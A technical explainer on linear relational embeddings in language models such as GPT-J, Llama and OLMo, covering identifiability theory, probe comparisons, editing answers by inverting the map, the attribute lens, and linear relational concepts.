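### Why the property holds in all equivalent models or in none

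Two models can give identical probabilities for every text and still have different hidden states. For example, rotating all of a model's final hidden states and the decoder head's vectors in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged. If linearity depended on such internal details, a linear relation found in GPT-J would be weak evidence about any other model, even one with the same predictions.

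Marconato and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it does not depend on them. The simplest case is two models with the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions, where the hidden states and the differences between the decoder vectors each span the whole space. Earlier work had shown that if two such models give the same probabilities, their states differ only by an invertible matrix M, so that h(x) = M h′(x) for every text x. Substituting this into the definition gives

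M h′(t + q) = A M h′(t) + a

and multiplying by the inverse of M gives

h′(t + q) = (M⁻¹AM) h′(t) + M⁻¹a

This is again an affine map, so the relation is linear in the second model too. The argument works in reverse, so the relation is linear in both models or in neither. The same algebra applies if the equation holds only for some texts, such as the names of musicians.

The full theorem allows models with different numbers of dimensions and states that don't span the space, but it requires the map for a relation to use only the parts of the hidden state that affect next-token scores. To see why, suppose one coordinate never affects any token's score. One model could store a value z there, and another model with the same predictions could store z³. A map that uses z and is affine in the first model would not be affine in the second.

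This condition is probably easy to meet in practice. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so its decoder vectors can easily span the space.

When the conditions hold, whether a relation is linear depends only on the model's predictions, so if two models make the same predictions, the relation is linear in both or in neither, however they were trained. The theorem doesn't explain why any relation is linear, and Marconato and colleagues leave that question to future work.

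It also covers only the last layer. Two models with the same predictions could organise their middle layers quite differently, and LREs usually take the subject's representation from those layers.

A larger difficulty is that no two separately trained models have exactly the same predictions, and nearly equal predictions do not guarantee that the models' representations are linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues prove this by constructing pairs of models. For example, a classifier might represent its answers as arrows pointing in different directions from the center of a circle, and place each input close to the arrow for its correct answer. A second classifier does the same, but with the answers in a different order around the circle. If the arrows get longer while the inputs stay in place, both classifiers give nearly all the probability to the correct answer. The difference between their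 predictions shrinks towards zero, because they disagree only about how to divide the small remaining probability among the wrong answers. But for some orderings, no linear map takes one classifier's arrangement of inputs to the other's, however long the arrows are.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, where models with similar accuracy sometimes had substantially different representations. They also define a stricter distance, based on log-probabilities, and closeness by this measure guarantees similar representations. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure.

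The theorem therefore can't explain the agreement between GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B on which relations are most linear. These models have different vocabularies and predictions, and the LRE scores come from earlier layers. The agreement is an empirical finding that probably depends on similar training data and architectures.

### A probe trained on the model's probabilities

The definition suggests a direct test, which is to train the linear classifier and see how well it matches the model. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (May 2026) reports such a test at several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For a text t and a permitted answer y, the probe's probability is

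r(y | t) = exp(w_y · h(t) + b_y) / Σ exp(w_y′ · h(t) + b_y′)

where h(t) is now the hidden state at the chosen layer and the sum runs over the permitted answers y′. Training adjusts the vectors w_y and the numbers b_y to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's probabilities p, averaged over N texts:

(1/N) Σᵢ Σ_y p(y | tᵢ, q) log [ p(y | tᵢ, q) / r(y | tᵢ) ]

If the model gives "past" a probability of 90 per cent and "present" 10 per cent, and the probe gives them 60 and 40, the divergence is 0.9 × log(1.5) + 0.1 × log(0.25), or about 0.23, even though both rank "past" first.

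The researchers used four sets of sentences, with 80 per cent of each for training and the rest for testing.

| Question about the sentence | Sentences | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which language is it in? | 9,542 | 20 |
| Is it in the past, present or future tense? | 10,000 | 3 |
| Is it a fact or an opinion? | 8,090 | 2 |
| Is it true or false? | 9,123 | 2 |

One of the false sentences is "The capital city of Laos is Vienna." The model receives the question and the allowed answers before the sentence, but the probe reads a hidden state computed from the sentence alone. The formal definition puts the query last, and the researchers acknowledge that their results might not carry over.

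As a control, they trained the same probe on shuffled hidden states, pairing each sentence's state with the model's answer to a different sentence. This probe can learn which answers are more common, but nothing about individual sentences.

They also checked for answers that hardly vary, which would make a relation trivially linear. Their collapse score is

1 − H(average of p) + average of H(p)

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the model is certain of "true" for half the sentences and certain of "false" for the other half, the average distribution is even and each individual one is not, so the score is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If every sentence gets the same probabilities, the two entropies cancel and the score is 1. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.91 on fact and opinion, so a probe could tell us very little there. The other scores were between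 0.05 and 0.57.

### Results for the probe and the LRE

The main comparison uses the middle layer of each model, layer 16 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 for Gemma-2-2B. The table shows each method's F1 score for predicting the model's top answer. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most cases of an answer and rarely gives it in other cases.

| Question | Llama: control | Llama: LRE | Llama: probe | Gemma: control | Gemma: LRE | Gemma: probe |
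|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.05 | ≤ 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Tense | 0.36 | ≤ 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Fact or opinion | 0.47 | ≤ 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| True or false | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The probe, a linear classifier on the sentence's hidden state, predicts Llama-3.1-8B's answers well on all four questions. This includes fact and opinion, where the model's answers are often wrong and no more accurate than always choosing the more common label.

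The results for Gemma-2-2B are weaker than the comparison with the control suggests. A simpler baseline, which gives every sentence the model's average probabilities, has a divergence equal to one minus the collapse score, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of answers. For language in Gemma-2-2B, this is 0.78 × log(20), or about 2.3. The probe's divergence was only slightly better, at 2.19, while the control's was 6.16. The control probably does so badly because it fits chance patterns in the shuffled data. On true and false, the baseline's divergence would be about 0.54, and the probe's was 0.42.

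In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the probe's divergence was 0.06 for language and 0.02 for tense, compared with about 1.6 and 0.5 for the simple baseline. This is strong evidence that the model's answers to these two questions are close to linear by the definition, at least at the middle layer.

### Does the LRE miss linear structure?

The researchers conclude that the LRE misses some linear properties that their probe detects. The gap in the table is large, but the two methods performed different tasks.

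The probe learned from about 6,500 to 8,000 sentences per question, while the LRE used five examples, which can cover at most five of the 20 languages. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2023 that a regression on eight examples does worse than the Jacobian, so the ranking of the methods may depend mainly on how much data they get. The choice of training objective seems to matter less. A linear support vector machine trained on only the model's top answers had F1 scores within 0.03 of the probe's for Llama-3.1-8B.

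The probe's task is also narrower. For tense in Llama-3.1-8B, its three vectors and three constants, about 12,000 numbers in total, are fitted only to choose between three words. The LRE estimates a far larger matrix, which should give the right scores for the whole vocabulary.

The two methods needed different prompts, which changed the answers they had to predict. With the LRE's prompt, Gemma-2-2B's outputs on language leaned heavily towards "Arabic" and "Swahili", and Llama-3.1-8B's outputs on fact and opinion leaned heavily towards "False". On language in Gemma-2-2B, the LRE had an F1 score of only 0.01 against the sentences' true languages, but its divergence from the model was 0.45, much lower than the probe's 2.19. Its divergence was also lower for true and false in Gemma-2-2B, at 0.10 against the probe's 0.42. The LRE's targets may have been easier, so these figures don't show that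 it is the better method, but the same objection applies to the probe's lead in F1.

The LRE's settings may also have hurt its results. The researchers tried slope factors up to 5, and 5 was the best value in four of the eight combinations of model and question, including the three on which the LRE did badly in Llama-3.1-8B, so a larger value might have worked better. For fact and opinion in that model, layer 6 did best in their search, but the published comparison uses layer 16.

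Even with equal data and settings, the methods could disagree, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, while the Jacobian reflects only how later layers use the state at a given position. For example, the model can attend to any word in a sentence to identify its language, so the state at the last word may indicate the language clearly and still have little effect on the answer.

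A low LRE score is therefore evidence that the model's own step from subject to answer is not close to the particular affine map that the Jacobian gives. It is not enough to support the broader conclusion that the model's knowledge "is not linearly encoded".

### What a fair comparison would need

Both methods should be tested on predicting the same answers, with the same prompt, layer and list of permitted tokens. Each should be run with five examples, then fifty, then thousands. The slope factor should be chosen on separate sentences, from a range wide enough that the best value isn't at its edge.

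Another useful test would be to keep the LRE's matrix and refit only the slope factor and one constant per answer. If this removed the lean towards "Arabic" and "Swahili", the Jacobian would have found the right directions and the error would be in the constant term. Otherwise, the error would be in the matrix itself.

None of this would settle the question for mothers or chief executives, because the probe cannot be applied to them in its present form. It learns a separate vector for each answer and needs several examples of each. The dataset has almost as many chief executives as companies, so the right answer for an unseen company would usually be a name the probe was never trained to give. A suitable test would be to train one affine map to produce h(t + q) and pass the result through the model's own decoder head, which already has a vector for every token. Such a map could give names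 absent from its training data, as an LRE can, but the dataset has far too few companies to determine the map.

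## Editing the model's answer by inverting the map

A map can predict a model's answers without describing how the model computes them. Suppose jazz musicians in a dataset usually play the trumpet. A regression could then predict "trumpet" from the part of the representation that indicates jazz, even if that part has no effect on the model's answer. Replacing "jazz" with "folk" in the representation would then change the regression's prediction but not the model's answer.

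Directions that classify subjects about equally well can differ in how reliably they edit the model's answer. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* compares ways of finding a direction in GPT-J's hidden states for an attribute such as being located in France. Two standard methods, averaging hidden states and training a linear support vector machine, classified new subjects with accuracies of 0.73 and 0.75. But edits along the averaged directions succeeded in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for the support vector machine.

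An LRE is less vulnerable to this problem than a regression because its matrix comes from the model's own derivatives. But derivatives describe the effect of very small changes, and the representations of a trumpeter and a guitarist may be far apart. Hernandez and colleagues therefore tested larger changes. They used the map to calculate how s would have to change for GPT-J to give a different object, made that change, and ran the remaining layers. They call the share of these edits that succeed causality.

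### Solving for the change in s

Let s be the representation of Miles Davis and o the model's output for him, which decodes to "trumpet". Let s′ and o′ be the same vectors for Cat Stevens, for whom the model answers "guitar". If the LRE holds for both musicians, then

o = βWs + b

o′ = βWs′ + b

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the constant:

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

If W has an inverse, the change that turns s into s′ is

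Δs = s′ − s = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

As mentioned earlier, Hernandez and colleagues leave out the factor 1/β to make the edits stronger. Their edit is

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

With GPT-J's slope factor of 2.25, Δs is 2.25 times as large as the derivation implies. The edit adds Δs to the hidden state at "Davis" after the chosen layer and changes no other position. It succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top token. As with faithfulness, only the first token of the object counts.

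The calculation is a real test of the map because it estimates a guitarist's representation from Cat Stevens's output, o′, without using his own representation, s′.

The edit affects a single forward pass (one run of the model on one prompt) and leaves the weights unchanged. The next time someone asks about Miles Davis, the model will answer "trumpet" unless they apply the edit again. ROME, a method published in 2022, instead rewrites weights in one of the model's multi-layer perceptrons, so the change persists across prompts.

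### Why the full inverse fails

Dividing by very small singular values can ruin an edit. Suppose W has 2 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the desired change in the output is (1, 0.05). The 1 is the difference between "trumpet" and "guitar", and the 0.05 is noise. The full inverse divides the first entry by 2 and the second by 0.01, so it moves s by (0.5, 5). The edit is about ten times as long as it needs to be, and nearly all of it comes from the noise.

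A rank-one inverse uses only the direction with the largest singular value, 2, so it moves s by (0.5, 0). Under the map, this changes the output by (1, 0), which is the intended change without the noise.

If the model were exactly affine, an edit using the full inverse would produce exactly the requested output. But the map is only an approximation, and it may not hold for a hidden state so far from that of any real subject.

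For a general matrix, write W as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where σᵢ is a singular value, vᵢ is the input direction that W stretches by that amount, and uᵢ is the output direction that vᵢ goes to. The low-rank pseudoinverse keeps the k largest singular values:

W† = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (1/σᵢ) vᵢuᵢᵀ

Hernandez and colleagues chose the rank k separately for each relation. In GPT-J, where the full rank is 4,096, k ranged from 17 for the gender of a first name to 243 for antonyms. Causality rose as k increased to about 256 and then declined, while faithfulness stayed stable.

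This difference makes sense, because predicting an object means multiplying by the small singular values, while editing means dividing by them. In the two-dimensional example, including the second singular value changes the map's output for the input (1, 1) only from (2, 0) to (2, 0.01), but it changes the edit from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 5). In Llama-2-7B, whose hidden states also have 4,096 dimensions, *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* found that inverted LREs worked best at a rank of about 200.

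The low rank also limits what an edit can change. If the LRE holds exactly, then

W†(o′ − o) = βP(s′ − s)

where P keeps the k input directions with the largest singular values and removes the rest. The edit therefore moves Miles Davis towards Cat Stevens in at most a few hundred directions and leaves him unchanged in all the others. Within the directions it keeps, it overshoots by a factor of β. If Miles Davis has the value 0 along one of them and Cat Stevens has 1, the edited state has 2.25.

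Hernandez and colleagues describe the edited state as essentially an approximation of s′. By this calculation, it is closer to the state for Miles Davis with some of Cat Stevens's features added in exaggerated form. The exaggeration may be necessary because the edit doesn't change other parts of the prompt, which still make "trumpet" more likely.

### Results in GPT-J

In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues reported a mean causality of 0.81 in GPT-J, compared with a mean faithfulness of 0.59. Of the 46 relations with published scores, 24 scored above 0.90 on causality and six scored below 0.50. The table shows a selection of the 46.

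| Relation | Rank of the inverse | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city of a country | 68 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Currency of a country | 88 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Comparative of an adjective | 121 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Professional sport | 117 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Country of a city | 115 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Instrument a person plays | 198 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Task done by a tool | 145 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
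| Headquarters of a company | 126 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Mother of a person | 170 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Chief executive of a company | 173 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Constellation of a star | 152 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Evolution of a Pokémon | 206 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

These scores are for the layer and rank at which edits worked best, so they are somewhat optimistic. The prompt's wording had little effect on them. Causality ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 across four prompts about capital cities, and from 0.55 to 0.58 across three prompts about a person's occupation.

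In GPT-J, the correlation between causality and faithfulness across relations was 0.84 when Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and rank to maximize causality, and 0.74 when they chose them to maximize faithfulness. With settings chosen for causality, it was similar in GPT-2-XL (0.85) and LLaMA-13B (0.83). The choice of slope factor raised the GPT-J figure, as explained earlier.

Relations with higher causality tend to have higher faithfulness, but successful edits do not guarantee accurate predictions. The LRE for currencies can change the model's answer in 98 per cent of cases but predicts it in only 58 per cent. Hernandez and colleagues' conclusion that an LRE is faithful whenever it causally influences the model's predictions is therefore too strong.

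### Comparing the edit with direct replacement

The researchers also directly replaced the representation of Miles Davis with that of Cat Stevens. They call this replacement the oracle and treat it as an upper bound. If the LRE recovers s′ well, its edit should work about as often as the oracle. For the relations they plotted layer by layer, the success rate of the LRE edits closely followed the oracle's.

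An edit could also succeed by writing the word "guitar" at the position of "Davis" for later layers to copy. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues replaced s with o′, the final hidden state that produces "guitar", and, in a separate test, with the decoder head's vector for "guitar". Both replacements gave different results from the LRE edits, which is evidence that the inverse does more than insert the answer.

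Each replacement deletes everything in s, whereas the LRE edit adds a vector to it, so the two are not quite comparable. Adding o′ − o to s without the inverse would be a closer control. Adding a random vector of the same length as the edit would also be useful, especially for relations with two possible answers, where any disturbance that stops the model from answering "man" may produce "woman". The perfect success rate for editing the gender associated with an occupation is therefore weaker evidence than a similar score for capital cities.

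Hernandez and colleagues also looked at the text that GPT-J generated after an edit. For Miles Davis, the edit changed the continuation from "trumpet in his band" to "guitar live with his band". After an edit from Coldplay to Foo Fighters, the model continued a sentence about Chris Martin by describing the Foo Fighters as a successful rock band. The researchers conclude from such examples that the edits preserve fluency.

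The causality measure counts an edit as successful when the model outputs the target object, even if that object is wrong for the subject in the prompt. In one example, the edited model was asked for the past tense of "close" and gave the target answer, "walked". The edit seems to have made the model treat the verb as if it were "walk".

### Why edits fail in later layers

By the later layers, attention has already carried information about the original subject to other positions. Suppose we edit the state at "Davis" after layer 20 of GPT-J's 28 layers. The positions "plays" and "the" could attend to the unedited state during the first 20 layers, so they may already contain information that favors "trumpet". The edited state can influence them only in the last eight layers, where it has to outweigh that information.

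Hernandez and colleagues call this effect leakage. They found that causality falls at an earlier layer than faithfulness, and that the oracle and the LRE edits fail at similar layers. The oracle inserts a real representation of the new subject, so an inaccurate inverse cannot explain its failure. Leakage also helps explain why the two measures agree less when the settings are chosen for faithfulness, since the best layer for prediction may be too late for editing.

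One remedy is to edit the subject's state at every layer, so that later positions never read an unedited version. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* reports such edits, which subtract a direction for the old object, found by inverting an LRE, and add one for the new object. Their average success rate was 0.84 in GPT-J and 0.78 in Llama-2-7B.

These rates are not comparable with the 2023 mean of 0.81, because their success test was more lenient, requiring only that the new object become more probable than the old one. For example, an edit meant to replace "trumpet" with "guitar" would count as a success if it left "guitar" at 20 per cent and "trumpet" at 10, even if "piano" were at 40 and the model would still answer "piano". The test also excluded relations in which every subject has its own object, such as capital cities.

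Even with edits at every layer, directions computed from earlier layers changed the answer more reliably, while directions from later layers were better at classifying subjects. Leakage from unedited states therefore cannot fully explain the difference. Another possible reason is that the edits take a direction computed at one layer and add it to the hidden states at all the others, and a direction from a late layer may not have the same effect in an early one.

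### Why edits succeed more often than predictions

Causality is higher than faithfulness for 44 of the 46 relations. The exceptions are comparatives, where both scores are above 0.90, and the constellations of stars. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that an LRE can be good enough for editing even when it does not fully capture the model's computation.

Editing is easier than prediction. The constant b cancels in the derivation, so errors in b that spoil a prediction don't affect an edit. The edit also starts from the right answer, because the calculation includes the model's own output for "guitar", whereas in prediction the map has to produce the object from s alone.

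The model's non-linear layers can also correct an inaccurate edit. The tanh function, used earlier to illustrate the slope factor, is an example. Suppose that an output near −1 means "trumpet" and one near 1 means "guitar", and that the input is −2 for a trumpeter and 2 for a guitarist. The slope is about 0.07 at both points and the averaged constant is zero, so without a slope factor the map predicts an output of 0.14 for the guitarist, while the true output is 0.96.

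Turning the trumpeter into a guitarist requires raising the output by 1.93. Dividing by the slope gives an input change of about 27, although a change of 4 would be enough. The edited input is about 25, far past the guitarist's, but tanh is almost exactly 1 there, so the answer is still "guitar". The map is inaccurate in both tasks, but the edit works because it only has to move the input to the right side of the curve.

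In a real model, unlike in the tanh example, a large edit can also disturb unrelated directions, which is why the full inverse fails. The example still shows how an edit can succeed on a relation that is far from affine.

### Edits in a newer model

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues measured causality in OLMo-7B, an open model from 2024. They generally prefer it to faithfulness because a map can be faithful merely by repeating a token that the model predicts very often, especially early in training. Repeating one answer doesn't help with causality, because an edit always aims for a different object.

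Their scores may also follow a more lenient rule than the 2023 scores. They distinguish "soft" from "hard" causality, and only hard causality requires the new object to be the model's top token.

In the fully trained model, causality was within 11 per cent, on average, of the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. Only two of the 24 relations, the constellations of stars and the makers of products, had an accuracy far above their causality. OLMo-7B named the right constellation in 84 per cent of cases, but edits worked in only 44 per cent. Edits also did poorly on both relations in GPT-J (0.27 and 0.54), so the exceptions are probably not specific to one model.

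Merullo and colleagues also estimated LREs from examples that OLMo-7B gets wrong. These maps had about the same average causality and faithfulness as maps estimated from correct examples. This fits the view that the Jacobian describes how the model reads an attribute from s, a process that may be similar whether or not the attribute is correct.

### Side effects

An edit that changes the intended answer may also change others. If we edit s so that the model says Miles Davis plays the guitar, the model should still say that he was born in Alton. The oracle would fail this test because it replaces everything in s with information about Cat Stevens. The LRE edit is more limited, but its causality score doesn't measure whether other answers stay the same.

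Editing the answer for one relation may also change the answers for others. Rohweder and colleagues found that the subject terms of "capital city" and "largest city" are partly interchangeable in OLMo-3-7B, as are those of an athlete's sport and position. If two relations depend on similar directions in s, an edit for one will tend to change the other. For example, an edit that changes the model's answer for Australia's capital might also change its answer for Australia's largest city. This is a prediction, since Rohweder and colleagues made no such edits.

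Research on other editing methods has produced suitable tests. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) studies edits to a model's activations and uses the RippleEdits benchmark. One RippleEdits example changes the model's answer about who the musician Prince's sibling is. After the edit, the model should still give the same answers about unrelated facts about Prince, but if asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, it should give the new person's profession. The edit should also work when the prompt uses Prince's full name, Prince Roger Nelson.

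*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) describes similar tests on family relations. After an edit gives a woman a new husband, the model should name her as that man's wife and him as the father of her children. Other facts about the family, and facts about other families, should not change. The published scores are averages over 50 separate edits.

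An LRE edit would have trouble with the consistency tests because it changes the hidden state at the woman's name in one prompt. A question about the new husband's wife need not contain her name, so there would be nothing to edit, and the model would answer as before. The tests for unwanted changes suit it better. For example, one could edit the model's answer about which instrument a musician plays, then apply the same Δs when asking about the musician's birthplace, native language and occupation.

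### What a successful edit proves

Successful edits are good evidence that the directions found by the inverse affect the model's answer, for large changes as well as small ones. They don't prove that the model stores the fact at the edited position or layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that ROME could insert a false fact into GPT-J at almost any layer, with an average score of 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every layer except the last. If edits work at nearly every layer, success at one layer is weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

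Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem when editing for truthfulness. Earlier research had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a model based on LLaMA, and had made the model more truthful by editing their outputs. Simple edits worked much better at these heads than at random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, random heads often did just as well as the selected ones, and both were about as effective as fine-tuning the whole model for truthfulness. They then tried editing 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, though none of the five had stood out in the probes.

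This objection is weaker for LREs. Wang and Veitch trained their edits to produce the desired behaviour, and a flexible enough edit can exploit almost any part of a model. An LRE edit comes from a fixed formula, with only the layer and rank tuned for success, so it is much less likely to produce the right capital by accident. Even so, a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen layer is the only place where the model could read the capital.

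The edits also suggest that a relation can have linear structure even when faithfulness is low. For chief executives, the LRE predicts GPT-J's answer for only 6 per cent of companies, but edits produce the intended name in 31 per cent of cases. The dataset has 287 chief executives with 208 different first tokens, so random changes would rarely produce the intended one. The map must therefore capture some directions that affect which name the model outputs.

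## Reading attributes out of hidden states

If an LRE captures directions that affect the model's answer, we can also use it to find out what a hidden state contains, including facts the model never outputs. Hernandez and colleagues built a tool to do this in 2023, and later researchers have inverted the map or removed the relation from it.

### The attribute lens

The attribute lens of Hernandez and colleagues applies the LRE for one relation to any hidden state h, then passes the result through the decoder head D. The output, D(LRE(h)), ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer for that relation. For "plays the instrument", for example, it ranks tokens as candidates for the instrument the subject plays. One can apply the lens at every position and layer of a prompt, whatever the prompt is about.

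The logit lens, the earlier baseline, computes D(h) with no map and shows candidates for the next token instead. It works best in late layers, where the hidden state is close to its final form, and often gives meaningless fragments in early layers. The tuned lens, published by Nora Belrose and colleagues in 2023, corrects for this by training an affine map for each layer, but it still predicts the next token.

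Hernandez and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prompt "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley, a US senator, had played basketball and studied at Princeton, but the prompt mentions neither. An attribute lens for sports and another for universities both predicted these attributes with high scores from the hidden states at the tokens of his name. The logit lens, applied to the same hidden states, showed only what GPT-J might write next.

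A more traditional way to look for such facts is to train a classifier on hidden states, but the classifier may learn the task itself. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, so a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred states. It could learn from its training data that certain names belong to basketball players, even if GPT-J had never connected those names with the sport. The attribute lens avoids this problem because its matrix comes from the model's derivatives. It can also return any token, while a classifier is limited to a fixed list.

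The lens always ranks some token first, even when we apply the sports lens to a novelist or to the word "was". When a hidden state contains nothing relevant, the constant term largely determines the result, and it favors typical answers. A plausible reading for one subject is therefore weak evidence unless the lens gives different readings for other subjects.

### Prompts that lead GPT-J into a falsehood

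Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the lens can find a true answer when the model gives a false one. They wrote prompts that lead GPT-J to name the wrong object for facts it otherwise gets right. A repetition prompt states a falsehood (for example, that the capital city of England is Oslo) twice and leaves a third copy of the sentence unfinished. An instruction prompt states the falsehood and tells the model to repeat it exactly. They used 11,891 prompts of each kind and applied the lens to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, here "England". The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the true object ranked first, in the top two and in the top three.

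| Prompt | Source of the ranking | First | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | GPT-J's output | 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Repetition | Attribute lens | 54 | 65 | 71 |
| Instruction | GPT-J's output | 3 | 17 | 25 |
| Instruction | Attribute lens | 63 | 73 | 78 |

GPT-J almost never ranked the true object first, while the lens did so for more than half of the prompts. The lens has a smaller lead in the top-three column, especially for repetition prompts, where GPT-J's own top three included the true object 41 per cent of the time. Some of these cases may involve relations with only two likely answers, such as "man" and "woman". If the false one ranks first, the true one has a good chance of ranking second.

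Hernandez and colleagues describe such outputs as contradicting the model's internal knowledge. Whether GPT-J "knows" that London is the capital while it writes "Oslo" depends on what we take the lens to measure. GPT-J produces "Oslo" at the end of the prompt, where attention can copy the word from an earlier sentence. The lens reads an earlier position, "England", where enrichment adds facts about the country. LREs work about as well on a subject's name alone, so the lens may find "London" here for much the same reason as it would if the prompt were just "England".

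On this reading, the model knows the fact only in the sense that the false sentences have not removed the information it normally uses to produce "London". The test gives no evidence that GPT-J represents "London" as true and "Oslo" as false, or that it detects any conflict between them. The lens supplies the question about capital cities and could return "London" whether or not GPT-J does any of this. The output also isn't deceptive in any ordinary sense, since the prompt instructs the model to produce the false sentence.

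Two more measurements would make the test easier to interpret. The first is the lens's score on the same facts without the false sentences, which would show whether the lens misses the true object because the falsehood changed the hidden state or because the map is inaccurate. The mean faithfulness of GPT-J's maps, 0.59, lies between the two first-choice scores. This fits the explanation that the map is inaccurate, but the mean weights every relation equally, while the test weights every prompt equally. The second measurement is the score of the constant term alone, which would show how many true objects the lens finds just by favoring common answers.

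Inaccurate maps also limit the lens as a detector of false statements. In an average relation, GPT-J's map disagrees with the model for 41 per cent of the subjects for which the model answers correctly. A detector that flagged every difference between the lens and the output would therefore often flag true answers. For capital cities, with a faithfulness of 0.88, it would flag about one true answer in eight. For chief executives, it would flag almost every true answer.

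### One direction for each object

The attribute lens starts from a subject and returns an object. Inverting the map gives a direction for each object, which we can compare with any subject's hidden state. David Chanin, Anthony Hunter and Oana-Maria Camburu developed this approach in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* and call the directions linear relational concepts (LRCs). The LRC for "located in France" should point in a similar direction to the hidden state for Paris, but not to those for Berlin or Tokyo.

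They first estimate an LRE from 20 examples, spread as evenly as possible over the relation's objects. Then, for every training prompt whose answer is France, they take the object representation o, subtract the constant b, and multiply by W†, the low-rank inverse used for editing. The direction is the average over these prompts,

v = mean of W†(o − b)

which they rescale to length 1.

If the LRE holds exactly, then o − b = Ws and W†(o − b) = Ps, where P keeps only the input directions that W stretches most. The LRC for France is then the average representation of the French cities, without the features that have little effect on the answer. A plain average of the same hidden states would keep those features, so if most of the French cities in the training data were ports, it would lean towards ports in every country.

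Chanin and colleagues also changed how they estimate the LRE, since they don't need it to predict a token. They average the hidden states over all the object's tokens, which helps to separate objects whose names start the same way, such as Bill Gates and Bill Clinton. They take these states from layer 21 in Llama-2-7B, whose last layer is 31, and from layer 20 in GPT-J. They use only examples that the model answers correctly, and they drop the slope factor because rescaling each direction to length 1 would cancel it.

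To classify a subject, they compute the dot product of its hidden state with the LRC for each object in the relation and choose the object with the largest result. To steer the model from an old object to a new one, they add

Δs = α‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

to the subject's hidden state at every layer, where ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state at that layer. They chose the strength α by experiment, at 0.05 for GPT-J and 0.075 for Llama-2-7B. Both directions have length 1, so their difference has a length of at most 2, and an edit in GPT-J is never more than a tenth as long as the hidden state it changes.

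### Comparison with trained classifiers

Chanin and colleagues compared LRCs with a linear support vector machine, a standard trained classifier, and with plain averages of hidden states. They trained on half of the 2023 dataset and tested on the other half. They left out relations in which every subject has its own object. Their steering test requires only that the new object become more probable than the old one.

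| Method | Llama-2-7B: accuracy | Llama-2-7B: steering | GPT-J: accuracy | GPT-J: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRC | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| LRC from the last layer and first token | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Plain average | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The second row uses the original 2023 kind of object representation, which helps separate the effects of the method's parts. In Llama-2-7B, this version classifies subjects barely better than the support vector machine, so most of the LRC's lead in accuracy comes from the new choice of layer and tokens. In GPT-J, fewer than 50 of about 2,150 test objects have more than one token, so the gain from 0.78 to 0.81 must come almost entirely from the new choice of layer.

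Neither change improves steering. The original kind of object representation does equally well in Llama-2-7B and slightly better in GPT-J. The LRC's steering advantage over the trained classifier therefore seems to come from the inverted Jacobian itself.

The LRC's lead in accuracy is also less robust than its lead in steering. The scores in the table count every relation equally. When Chanin and colleagues counted every subject equally, the LRC and the support vector machine were about equally accurate in GPT-J. The LRC was significantly more accurate in one of five random splits of the data, the support vector machine was in another, and the remaining three showed no significant difference. The LRC probably gains most in relations with few subjects, where a classifier has little to learn from. Its lead in accuracy for Llama-2-7B and its lead in steering for both models were significant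 in all five splits.

When Chanin and colleagues estimated each LRE from a single example, the results were better if that example had a different object from the LRC. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy was 0.31 when the example had the same object, such as a French city for "located in France", and 0.69 when it had a different one. Steering success was 0.31 and 0.70 respectively. The researchers say they do not understand why, but they suspect that examples with other objects have a regularising effect, keeping the direction from fitting too closely to particular examples.

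The formula suggests a more specific reason. With a single example s₀, the constant is b = F(s₀) − Js₀, and W is J, so

W†(o − b) = W†(o − F(s₀)) + Ps₀

If s₀ represents a French city, then o and F(s₀) both decode to "France", and the first term is close to zero. The second term is the filtered representation of one city, including features it shares with cities everywhere. If s₀ represents a German city, the first term adds the change from Germany to France, which is the contrast required for classification.

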